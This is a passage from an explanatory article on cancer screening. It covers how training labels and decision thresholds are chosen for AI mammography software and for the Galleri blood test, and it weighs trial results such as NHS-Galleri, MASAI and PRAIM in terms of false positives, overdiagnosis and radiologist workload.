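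Pathologists also disagree about the label, mostly in early disease, which screening aims to find. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists examined 792 skin lesions that doctors suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on only 424, and disagreement was particularly marked for early-stage melanomas. Similarly, in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck describes a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which agreement was 96% for invasive breast cancer but 48% for atypia, a benign abnormality of the cells. Developers often settle such disagreements by majority vote, so the classifier is trained on a five-to-three split as if it were unanimous. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* lists majority vote as one method of preparing what the field calls "ground truth".

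Adamson and Welch propose having a diverse panel of pathologists label each sample and training the classifier on three categories: everyone sees cancer, nobody sees cancer, and the panel disagrees. Doctors could then treat people in the disagreement category more cautiously. In a newspaper article, they argue that a patient with an early-stage diagnosis should be more optimistic if some pathologists doubted that it was cancer.

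Keeping the split in a panel's votes seems worthwhile, since a majority vote discards that information. But it only partly fixes the problem, because eight pathologists can all agree that a tumour is cancer even if it would never have spread. Their agreement about its appearance is weak evidence of how it will grow. A classifier trained to predict how untreated tumours behave would address the problem directly, but doctors treat nearly all the tumours they diagnose, so there is very little data to train it on.

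### Whether newer systems find more dangerous cancers

One reply is that most of the additional cancers recent systems find are higher-risk. Kelly and colleagues found that the Google system's sensitivity exceeded the first human reader's by more for higher-risk cancers (0.55 against 0.44) than for lower-risk ones (0.53 against 0.47). When they simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI, the new arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, 215 of them higher-risk, and missed 40 that the two had found, 35 of them higher-risk.

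These numbers are evidence against the idea that the AI mainly finds trivial disease, but they don't show that overdiagnosis would fall. The new arrangement found 16 lower-risk cancers and lost 5, a net increase of 11, although most of the gain was in other cancers. Kelly and colleagues also define "higher-risk" broadly, as every invasive cancer plus high-grade cancers that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, so even a small invasive tumour that would have taken 30 years to cause a symptom counts as higher-risk.

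The interval cancers are better evidence because they usually come to light when a woman notices a symptom, so few of them can be harmless. The Google system flagged 25% of them on the earlier mammogram, but only 58% of those flags marked the exact spot where the cancer later appeared. In the other cases, a doctor who recalled the woman might have examined the wrong place and sent her home. A trial that uses AI in actual screening, such as Sweden's MASAI, can show whether interval cancers become less common.

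### Two labels with nearly the same AUC

Daysal and colleagues measured how much the choice of training label matters. Their model uses Danish health records (age, family history, prescriptions and past medical claims) rather than images to predict which women most need a mammogram. They trained one version to predict invasive tumours found by screening and another to predict abnormal mammograms, then estimated how screening had affected the women each version ranked as high-risk.

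| | Trained on invasive tumours | Trained on abnormal mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.629 | 0.625 |
| Fall in large tumours among high-risk women | 31% | 16% |
| Overdiagnosis rate among high-risk women | 32% | 61% |

These models have almost the same AUC, but the one trained on abnormal mammograms selects women whose overdiagnosis rate is about the same as the 59% for screening everybody. On this measure, it would do no better than inviting women at random. Daysal and colleagues explain that many abnormal mammograms are false alarms or tumours that may not grow, so a model that predicts abnormal mammograms well will pick out women prone to such false alarms and tumours.

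Abnormal mammograms are a natural thing to predict because every programme already records them and they far outnumber cancers. The better label still leaves an overdiagnosis rate of 32%, compared with 61% for the other. Both models are weak predictors, and these estimates rest on the same before-and-after comparison as the 59% figure. But the gap is large enough that a programme should check which label a model predicts before considering its AUC.

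### How the Galleri blood test works

Galleri, made by the US company GRAIL, screens for more than 50 types of cancer with one blood sample. Dying cells, including tumour cells, release fragments of DNA into the blood. The test measures methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. Cancer cells have abnormal patterns, many of which are shared by different cancers. A laboratory sequences the fragments, and a classifier uses the patterns to score how closely the sample resembles those from people with cancer.

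If the score reaches the threshold, the result is "cancer signal detected". The software then predicts where in the body the signal comes from, which it can do because methylation also differs between tissues. Doctors use the prediction to decide where to look. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports that when people with a positive result did have cancer, it was in one of the first two predicted sites more than 90% of the time.

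In Galleri's main trial, a person counts as having cancer if they are diagnosed within 12 months of the blood sample. A person with a positive result and normal scans therefore counts as a false positive, although GRAIL warns in its safety information that the scans may have missed a cancer.

### Why the threshold starts from specificity

GRAIL's designers aimed for a specificity of about 99.5%, meaning that about one in 200 people without cancer tests positive. They had good reason to aim so high, because few people develop cancer in any one year, the test is meant to be annual, and its false alarms add to those from breast and bowel screening. A positive result may also require doctors to search several organs.

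In the trial, about 15 or 16 people in every 1,000 tested were diagnosed with cancer within a year. A test with 95% specificity would give 49 false positives per 1,000 people, so even if it caught every cancer, only 24% of its positive results would be correct. Running a separate test for each cancer would give even more healthy people false alarms. With 50 tests, each with 99% specificity and independent errors, about 39% of healthy people would get at least one.

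GRAIL (2026) reported a specificity of 99.55% in NHS-Galleri, the trial in England. Of the 1,801 people with a positive result, 937 had cancer, for a positive predictive value of 52%. Combined with the test's sensitivity of 30.7%, these figures imply roughly 5 true positives, 4 false positives, 11 missed cancers and 980 true negatives for every 1,000 tests.

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months |
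|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Negative result | 10.7 | 980.1 |

There were between four and five false positives per 1,000 tests. Because people took the test every year, about 12 in 1,000 had at least one false positive over the three rounds. The predictive value was 58% in the first round, higher than the overall figure, because that round also picked up cancers that had gone undiagnosed for some time.

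A positive result from Galleri, a multi-cancer blood test, is much more likely to be right than a recall from breast screening, where about one in four recalled women has cancer. But Galleri misses about two-thirds of cancers. Vohnoutka reports in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that oncologists worry about false reassurance from a negative result.

As with any fixed specificity, the exchange rate this target implies between false positives and cancers found depends on the ROC curve. The trial had about 64 people without cancer for every person with it. Suppose lowering the threshold would raise sensitivity by 10 points and lower specificity by 1 point. There would then be about six extra false positives for each extra cancer found. Breast screening programmes appear to accept far more than six, so on these invented numbers a committee might well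 want a lower threshold for Galleri, provided that finding the extra cancers did as much good as it does in breast screening.

### One threshold for more than 50 cancers

That proviso is hard to assess for a test covering so many diseases, because the consequences of a missed case and of a false positive both vary between cancers. According to GRAIL, 64.2% of people in England with bowel cancer survive five years after a stage III diagnosis and 11.0% after a stage IV diagnosis, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. For oesophageal cancer, the rates are 24.7% and 6.2%.

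These gaps probably exaggerate the benefit of an earlier diagnosis, but if they measured it accurately, missing a bowel cancer would be nearly three times as bad as missing an oesophageal one. Suppose a missed oesophageal cancer is as bad as 10 false positives. Doctors should then investigate anyone with at least a 9% chance of oesophageal cancer or about a 3% chance of bowel cancer. Finding a slow-growing prostate tumour might do more harm than missing it, in which case no probability of having one would be high enough to justify investigating. The harm of a false positive varies too, since a colonoscopy carries different risks from a liver biopsy.

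A single threshold doesn't account for these differences. In principle, a developer could set a different one for each predicted site, since the software already predicts where the cancer is. GRAIL or a screening committee would then have to say how bad it is to miss each type, and they would have little data to set the thresholds for the rarer cancers.

Galleri is better at finding many of the cancers that matter most. GRAIL and the trial team chose 12 types in advance, including lung, pancreatic, ovarian and bowel cancer, that together cause about two-thirds of cancer deaths in England. Sensitivity for these was 54.7%, compared with 30.7% for all cancers. Breast and prostate cancer, which are common and often slow-growing, are not among the 12. The difference in sensitivity probably has more to do with how much DNA different tumours release than with any decision about which cancers to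 prioritise.

### What NHS-Galleri found

NHS-Galleri recruited about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England who had no symptoms of cancer. Everyone gave a blood sample at the start and again after one and two years, and could continue with normal NHS screening. The researchers ran the Galleri test on samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants. According to NHS-Galleri, participants are not told which group they were in, because knowing might change how they looked after their health, although those with a positive result could work it out. Researchers followed participants' medical records for a median of 17 months after the third sample.

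The trial's main measure of success was the number of stage III and IV cancers, counted first in the 12 chosen types. The researchers had hypothesized that testing would reduce this number by 20%. The table gives the rate of diagnosis in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means the tested group had a lower rate of diagnosis.

| | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
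|---|---|---|
| All three rounds | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | 0.86 (0.744 to 0.998) |
| First round | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |

The trial missed its main goal. It was also large enough to rule out the reduction the researchers had hoped for, at least over this period, because the confidence interval for the combined stages extends only to an 8% reduction. The findings appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine and Nature Medicine in September 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*).

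### Two readings of the stage IV result

GRAIL emphasises the 14% fall in stage IV diagnoses, and the larger falls in the second and third rounds. It says the first round finds a backlog of existing cancers, so later rounds are a better guide to how an annual programme would eventually perform. It attributes the rise in stage III diagnoses partly to cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and partly to cancers that are also present in the control group but not yet diagnosed. In NHS-Galleri's summary of the results, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's chief investigators, calls the stage IV reduction clinically meaningful because the outlook for many cancers is far worse when they are diagnosed at stage IV than earlier.

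Sceptics say the trial failed its main test and a secondary result only just differs from no effect, since the upper end of the stage IV interval is 0.998. Researchers normally treat secondary results as suggestive once the main one has failed, because a trial that measures many things will find some differences by chance. This is why GRAIL calls the reduction "nominally" significant while Levin-Scherz says it did not reach significance. The steady improvement from round to round could also be chance, because the three confidence intervals overlap heavily. Levin-Scherz also quotes the editorial published with the trial, which gives "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening.

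The total number of cancers helps distinguish between these explanations. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers of all types in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Screening of any kind found 1,173 of the cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883. Cancers found in other ways, for example after symptoms, fell from 3,110 to 2,464, a difference of 646. So it seems that about three-quarters of the extra screen-detected cancers would have been diagnosed during the trial anyway.

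The other 237 cancers have no counterpart in the control group so far. If GRAIL is right about undiagnosed cancers, the control group's count should gradually catch up, and the combined rate of stage III and IV cancers should start to favour the test. Any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis. The trial team plans to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data, which will be informative, though somewhat less convincing than a success on the original schedule. Patient Care Online (2026) reported GRAIL's plan to extend follow-up in February, after the company had announced that the trial missed its goal.

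Galleri probably prevents some stage IV diagnoses, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and there is no good evidence yet that it reduces late-stage cancer overall.

### Why stage stands in for deaths

Patients want to live longer and avoid suffering, and the stage of a cancer matters to them mainly because it predicts these things. Stage is therefore a surrogate endpoint, an outcome researchers measure in place of the one they care about. Surrogates save time because deaths from cancer take years to accumulate. Levin-Scherz notes that NHS-Galleri was too small to detect a difference in mortality. The trial team will look at deaths in a few years.

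A fall in late-stage diagnoses need not lead to an equal fall in deaths. Patients diagnosed at stage III without a blood test tend to have slower-growing tumours than those diagnosed at stage IV. If the Galleri blood test finds a cancer at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, the tumour was about to spread, or had already spread, but too little for a scan to show. That patient may do worse than stage III survival rates suggest.

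Survival rates can also improve without anyone living longer. If a test finds a man's cancer at 64 instead of 67 and he still dies at 70, he now counts as a five-year survivor, but the only difference for him is that he knows about the cancer for three more years.

NHS-Galleri counted late-stage cancers, a number that overdiagnosis can't reduce. Many studies make the mistake of reporting the share of cancers found early instead. Overdiagnosis adds harmless early tumours to the total, which raises that share without helping anyone.

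Choosing which stages to count is a value judgement. Diagnosing a patient at stage III instead of stage IV is a complete success if the trial counts only stage IV, but makes no difference to the result if it counts both stages together. The survival figures suggest that counting only stage IV is more reasonable for bowel cancer than for oesophageal cancer, because most people diagnosed with stage III oesophageal cancer die within five years. GRAIL says it agreed the trial's objectives with NHS England, whose priority was to reduce diagnoses at both stages.

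The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is deciding whether to approve Galleri, defines success differently. When its advisory panel met on 23 September 2026, the ten voting members agreed unanimously that the test is safe, but split 6 to 4 on whether it is effective and 7 to 2, with one abstention, on whether its benefits outweigh its risks, according to a GRAIL announcement that Disabled World published as *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the panel wanted claims of "early" detection removed, and that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. Approval would therefore mean that the test detects cancer acceptably well, but would leave open whether people who take it live longer. GRAIL has sold Galleri without FDA approval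 since 2021 and, according to MedTech Dive, expects approval in the first part of 2027, well before the English trial can report on deaths.

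## Thresholds set by comparison with radiologists: breast screening

Galleri's designers had no existing service to compare with when they set their threshold, but developers of AI for breast screening do. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram, and a developer can set an AI's threshold so that it performs about as well as one of them. Nobody then has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer, because the programme keeps the trade-off its radiologists already make.

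A second reading of each mammogram finds few extra cancers for the labour it takes. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, so many plans for AI involve dropping some second readings.

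### Where the AI goes

| Role of the AI | What its threshold decides | Effect of lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Whether one or two radiologists read the images | More double reading |
| Second reader | Whether the AI votes for recall (if it disagrees with the radiologist, the images go to arbitration) | More arbitration and usually more recalls |
| Safety net or third reader | Which images radiologists look at again after clearing them | More second looks and usually more recalls |
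| Dismissal | Which images no radiologist reads | Fewer dismissals and more reading |
| Support during reading | Which spots the software marks on the images | More marks to check |

The threshold determines a woman's result by itself only when the AI is used for dismissal. In the other roles, a radiologist can overrule the AI, so the number of recalls also depends on how people respond to it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 26 studies, describes a Danish simulation in which sensitivity, arbitration and workload differed depending on whether the same algorithm replaced the first reader, the second reader or both.

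### Matching one reader

A radiologist has one sensitivity and one specificity, so her performance is a single point on the ROC plot, while the performance of an AI with an adjustable threshold is a curve. Researchers can set the threshold so that the AI matches either her sensitivity or her specificity. If the AI's curve passes above her point, the AI produces fewer false positives at her sensitivity and finds more cancers at her specificity. If the curve passes below her point, the reverse is true.

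*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) tested software whose ROC curve passed below the operating point of the first of two human readers. When the researchers matched the software to that reader's sensitivity, its recall rate was 4.0%, compared with the reader's 2.7%. When they matched it to the reader's specificity, its sensitivity was 58.6%, compared with 63.7%. They also simulated replacing the first reader with the software. The false positives in this table are estimates from the reported predictive values.

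| | Cancers found (of 2,041) | Recall rate | False positives | Arbitration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 1,301 | 2.7% | 5,660 | |
| AI alone, matched on specificity | 1,197 | 2.7% | 5,680 | |
| AI alone, matched on sensitivity | 1,301 | 4.0% | 9,020 | |
| Two human readers | 1,509 | 2.7% | 5,350 | 2.9% |
| Human and AI, matched on specificity | 1,522 | 2.7% | 5,400 | 4.0% |
| Human and AI, matched on sensitivity | 1,555 | 3.3% | 7,040 | 5.1% |

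When the AI reads alone, matching on sensitivity rather than specificity finds 104 more cancers but produces about 3,340 more false positives, or 32 per extra cancer. When the AI replaces the first of two readers, the figure is about 50 per extra cancer. Someone willing to accept up to 40 extra false positives per extra cancer would therefore match on sensitivity if the AI worked alone, and on specificity if it worked with a radiologist.

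These results are now mostly of historical interest. They also somewhat overstate the human readers' performance, because the label favours cancers that human readers found. Newer software can do better. The Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested found more cancers than the first reader at nearly the same specificity.

Matching an AI to radiologists' performance also reproduces local recall practices. In the Swedish and German studies described below, Swedish radiologists working without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 19 women per 1,000, while their German counterparts found 5.7 and recalled 38. The women differed in age and screening history, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who matched an AI to each group of radiologists would set quite different thresholds, without anyone having decided that a false alarm matters more in Sweden.

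### Matching one reader or the pair

An AI that works beside a radiologist should not necessarily match a single reader. Dembrower, Salim and colleagues (2023) tested the alternative on mammograms from Stockholm, using 1,684 examinations of women with cancer and 5,024 of healthy women. They weighted the healthy women to make the share of cancers realistic, and counted an examination as flagged if at least one reader found it abnormal.

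| | Sensitivity | Examinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| One radiologist and AI, with the AI matched to one radiologist | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| One radiologist and AI, with the pair matched to two radiologists | 78.6% | 7.0% |

Matching the AI to one radiologist doubles the number of flagged examinations, probably because the AI and a radiologist flag the same images less often than two radiologists do. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, choosing the single-reader match over the pair match finds about 0.27 more cancers and flags 56 more examinations per 1,000 women, or roughly 210 more examinations to discuss per extra cancer. The discussion would clear most of these women, so the main burden would be on radiologists' time.

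Setting the threshold to match the performance of a pair of radiologists suits a programme that wants to maintain its current detection rate with less labour. If the aim is to find more cancers, the programme has no particular reason to match radiologists and would do better to start by deciding how many false positives it would accept for each extra cancer found.

Researchers have used several rules to set the threshold. Of nine studies for which Ciurescu and colleagues could compare sensitivity and specificity, three matched a human reader's specificity, two maximised the Youden index on their evaluation data, and four used a cut-off supplied by the vendor or built into the model. The pooled sensitivity of 73.3% therefore averages over thresholds chosen for different reasons, and Ciurescu and colleagues warn against reading it as the answer to a single question.

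### The MASAI trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomised 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the others, the AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of women would get each score.

- One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
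- The software gave a special flag to the top 1%, which were those scoring 9.8 or more. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive.
- For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots. Radiologists read the images without the marks first, then turned them on.

These cut-offs are all shares of the population, not levels chosen to match a human reader, and they largely fix the workload in advance. If a tenth of women have two readings and the rest have one, there are 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction. Ciurescu and colleagues likewise describe workload savings in general as "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". Giving the top tenth a second reading was reasonable, since in earlier studies that group contained 87% to 90% of screen-detected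 cancers and 45% of interval cancers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

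| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only 7 more false positives. The false-positive figure is somewhat uncertain, but even an 11% increase, the top of the confidence interval, would mean only about one extra false positive per extra cancer. Every screening programme seems to accept far more false positives than that for each extra cancer found.

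The result for interval cancers, the trial's main measure, is less clear. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

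AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so 65 of the extra detections have no counterpart in the control group so far. Some of this difference may be chance. Without AI, the rest would have been found at the next screening round, surfaced later still, or never caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (not spread beyond the ducts where they began), with no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team plans to study the next round. If the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers in that round, the AI mostly found them earlier.

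The trial tested triage and detection support together, so their separate effects are unknown. Lång's team is now running the software on the control group's images to see whether radiologists who use it make fewer false-positive errors on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

### PRAIM in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study used software from the company Vara, which employs some of the researchers. Two radiologists still read every examination, and the AI had two thresholds.

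The software tags examinations that score below the lower threshold as normal. Developers set this threshold so that about 60% of examinations would get the tag, which radiologists can see in their worklist. The higher threshold is a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist clears one of these examinations, the software shows an alert that marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

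In the AI group, the safety net produced 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 337 recalls were false positives, about 1.7 for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

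Comparing the groups as a whole is harder, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and weight the data so that the groups had the same mix of radiologists and of AI tags. This gave the most weight to radiologists who used both viewers.

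| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The unadjusted figures imply about 12 extra false positives per extra cancer detected. After adjustment, the AI group has more cancers detected and fewer false positives. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and several alternative methods gave similar results. But the adjustment reverses the finding on false positives, so the conclusion depends on the statistical model having captured why radiologists chose the AI viewer. This is a good reason to give MASAI more weight.

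In situ cancers made up a larger share of the extra cancers in PRAIM (0.6 of 1.0 per 1,000 women) than in MASAI (23 of 76). PRAIM's increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Its better detection rate may therefore include more overdiagnosis, and its researchers say that only longer follow-up can show whether it does.

### A lower threshold or a better curve

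A programme can find more cancers by lowering a threshold, which moves it along its existing ROC curve and always reduces specificity. Better software, or a better combination of software and people, can improve the curve itself, and the programme may then find more cancers without more false alarms.

Ciurescu and colleagues studied 429 interval cancers in Sweden, and their results show that the first method can require many recalls to prevent one interval cancer. At a threshold that would recall 4% of women, AI correctly located enough cancers on the earlier mammograms to reduce interval cancers by an estimated 11.2%. Recalling 10% would raise the estimated reduction to 19.3%. At a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's control group, recalling the additional 6% would prevent about 0.14 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 420 or so additional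 recalls. However, some of those recalls would also find cancers that the next screen would otherwise have caught.

The MASAI results seem to reflect a better curve. So do the Danish results described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, although they compare the programme before and after it adopted AI, and other things may have changed too. A programme with a better curve can use the gain to find more cancers, reduce false alarms or reduce reading, depending on where it sets its thresholds.

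| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | False positives per 1,000 women | Change in human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 to 6.4 | 14.5 to 14.6 | 44% less |
| Denmark | 7.0 to 8.2 | 23.9 to 16.3 | 33.5% less |
| PRAIM, adjusted | 5.7 to 6.7 | 32.6 to 30.7 | Still two readers for every woman |

The Swedish MASAI trial used the gain from AI to detect more cancers and reduce radiologists' workload, but not to recall fewer healthy women. Denmark used it for all three. Sweden had less room to reduce false positives because its rate was already low.

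Among the six studies that Ciurescu and colleagues compared, recall fell by about 20% in the Danish programme and in an American practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and changed little in MASAI, PRAIM and another site comparison. They suggest that the direction depends more on where a programme sets its threshold and how it resolves disagreements between AI and radiologists than on the algorithm. That seems plausible, though these programmes also started from different recall rates and used different products. A programme told that AI reduces recalls should check which threshold was used and whom the AI was compared with.

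### Dismissing low-risk mammograms

Letting the AI clear some examinations with no human reading reduces radiologists' workload the most. PRAIM provides a rare estimate of how many cancers this would miss, because radiologists still read the examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Among the 262,055 such examinations across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women and found cancer in 45.

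Dismissing all these examinations would therefore have avoided 3,022 false positives and missed 45 cancers. For each cancer missed, it would have avoided 67 false positives and saved about 11,600 readings. Someone with an exchange rate of 37 would dismiss the examinations even if saving readings had no value. Someone with the rate of 111 that Fan and colleagues inferred for European programmes would dismiss them only if they valued saving 11,600 readings more than avoiding another 44 false positives.

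The 45 may be an undercount. Radiologists in the AI group found 13 cancers per 100,000 examinations tagged normal, compared with 23 in the control group. The tag may have made some readers less careful. However, the numbers are small, and the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose examinations were tagged normal, which does not fit that explanation well.

Dismissing a larger share of examinations misses more cancers for each false positive avoided, because the added examinations are more likely to show cancer. In the Norwegian simulation that Fan and colleagues used, dismissing 70% of mammograms avoided only about 24 false positives per cancer missed, though with different software. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a newer Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with three-dimensional mammography. The study estimated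 that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

Whether such a loss looks acceptable depends heavily on the comparison. Eisemann and colleagues simulated dismissal combined with the safety net and found that detection was still 16.7% higher than with standard reading, while recalls were 15% lower. Dismissal therefore appears to lose nothing relative to standard reading, but it misses cancers that radiologists found when they used the safety net and read every examination.

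Another approach sets the threshold by the risk among the women dismissed, which is closer to the cost-based rule than matching a reader is. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) count the cancers among dismissed examinations and calculate a 99% upper confidence limit for the true rate. They also recalculate the threshold repeatedly during training and penalise the model for giving cancers scores close to it. When they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on Canadian examinations, it could dismiss 13% of them at 98% sensitivity and 20% at 95%.

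A larger sample gives a stronger guarantee. The Canadian dataset has 5,997 examinations, so dismissing a fifth means dismissing about 1,200. Even if none of those women had cancer, the upper limit on their cancer rate would be about 4 per 1,000, nearly half the rate at which the English programme finds cancer in everyone it screens. A programme would need to test many more women to bring the limit down to a reassuring level, and it would still have to decide what limit is acceptable.

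### Less reading as a goal

MASAI's main test was for non-inferiority, meaning that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin for interval cancers "considering the interplay" with workload. This is one of the few cases in the field where researchers have explicitly weighed missed cancers against workload.

The 20% margin allows 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women (20% of 1.76), and the AI saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women. At the margin, one more interval cancer would therefore be acceptable for every 2,600 readings saved. Mean reading times in PRAIM were between 39 and 67 seconds, so 2,600 readings take very roughly one radiologist's working week. The margin is the worst outcome that a successful trial could fail to rule out, and the actual result was better. The ratio also does not seem out of line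 with current practice, since double reading takes 2,300 extra readings to find one more cancer. The interim safety limit was much looser, allowing the trial to continue if AI-supported reading found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, when standard reading was finding about 5.

**The case that this serves women.** A week spent on second readings is a week in which a radiologist is not examining women with lumps or doing biopsies on those already recalled. Where staff are short, a woman with symptoms may wait longer because two people are checking thousands of normal mammograms. Independent Nurse reported the hope that AI could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists in the UK to see more patients and cut waiting lists. If a programme cannot find enough readers, the real alternative to AI might also be late results or longer gaps between screens. And the second readings that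 MASAI dropped were probably not finding much. Scores from 1 to 9 held 10% to 13% of screen-detected cancers in earlier studies, or about 0.6 per 1,000 women. If second readers contribute the same share there as they do overall, dropping them costs roughly 0.05 cancers per 1,000, compared with a gain of 1.4 from the whole package. (Their share could be higher, since cancers with low scores may be harder to see.)

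One argument against setting thresholds by comparison with radiologists is that it sacrifices detection. A programme could instead keep both radiologists and add the AI. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI could send examinations to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to conventional reading. Replacing one radiologist gave a smaller benefit. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The labour saved on reading could also be used to find cancer in other ways. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a trial that used AI scores to choose 6.9% of women with normal mammograms for an MRI scan. This found about four times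 as many cancers per 1,000 scans as choosing women by breast density.

Non-inferiority adds to this concern. If a programme only has to do as well as before, it can keep raising its thresholds until the entire benefit of better software is less reading for radiologists. It would then miss cancers that the same software could have found at a lower threshold.

The argument for saving readers' time is strong where readers are scarce, but it depends on how the saved time is used. MASAI's outcomes included readings and cost-effectiveness but not other patients' waiting times, so the trial cannot show that women got anything in return for the second readings they lost. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the next British trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays.

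This choice didn't arise in MASAI, where detection rose while reading fell, but it will when programmes adjust the settings. Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions have started using AI and that starting is fairly easy, since they only need to integrate the software with existing systems. They also need a threshold, and the trial supports only one setting of one version of one product.

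### What EDITH can show

The UK's EDITH trial opened its first site, in Cambridgeshire, in November 2026. It has two AI arms and a control arm with standard double reading. In one AI arm, the software replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed. In the other, it triages the images before anyone reads them. At least one human reads every examination, so the trial does not test dismissal by AI alone. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that the trial will use five AI products, with one assigned to each centre at random.

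The trial's ISRCTN registration sets two main tests. An AI arm should find at least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women than the control arm, a difference the researchers based on MASAI. It should also lead to no more than 2 additional recalls per 1,000, a margin they chose in consultation with patient and public representatives.

Together, these tests are demanding. One more cancer and two more recalls means one extra false positive per extra cancer. Suppose a lower threshold found 1 more cancer per 1,000 women with 10 more recalls. Its exchange rate of 9 extra false positives per extra cancer would be much better than the rates current practice seems to imply, but the change would fail the recall test. The tests therefore favour software that gives the programme a better curve, and rule out most of what the programme could gain by changing the threshold to move along an existing curve. This protects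 healthy women from more recalls, but it is stricter than the trade-off the programme already makes.

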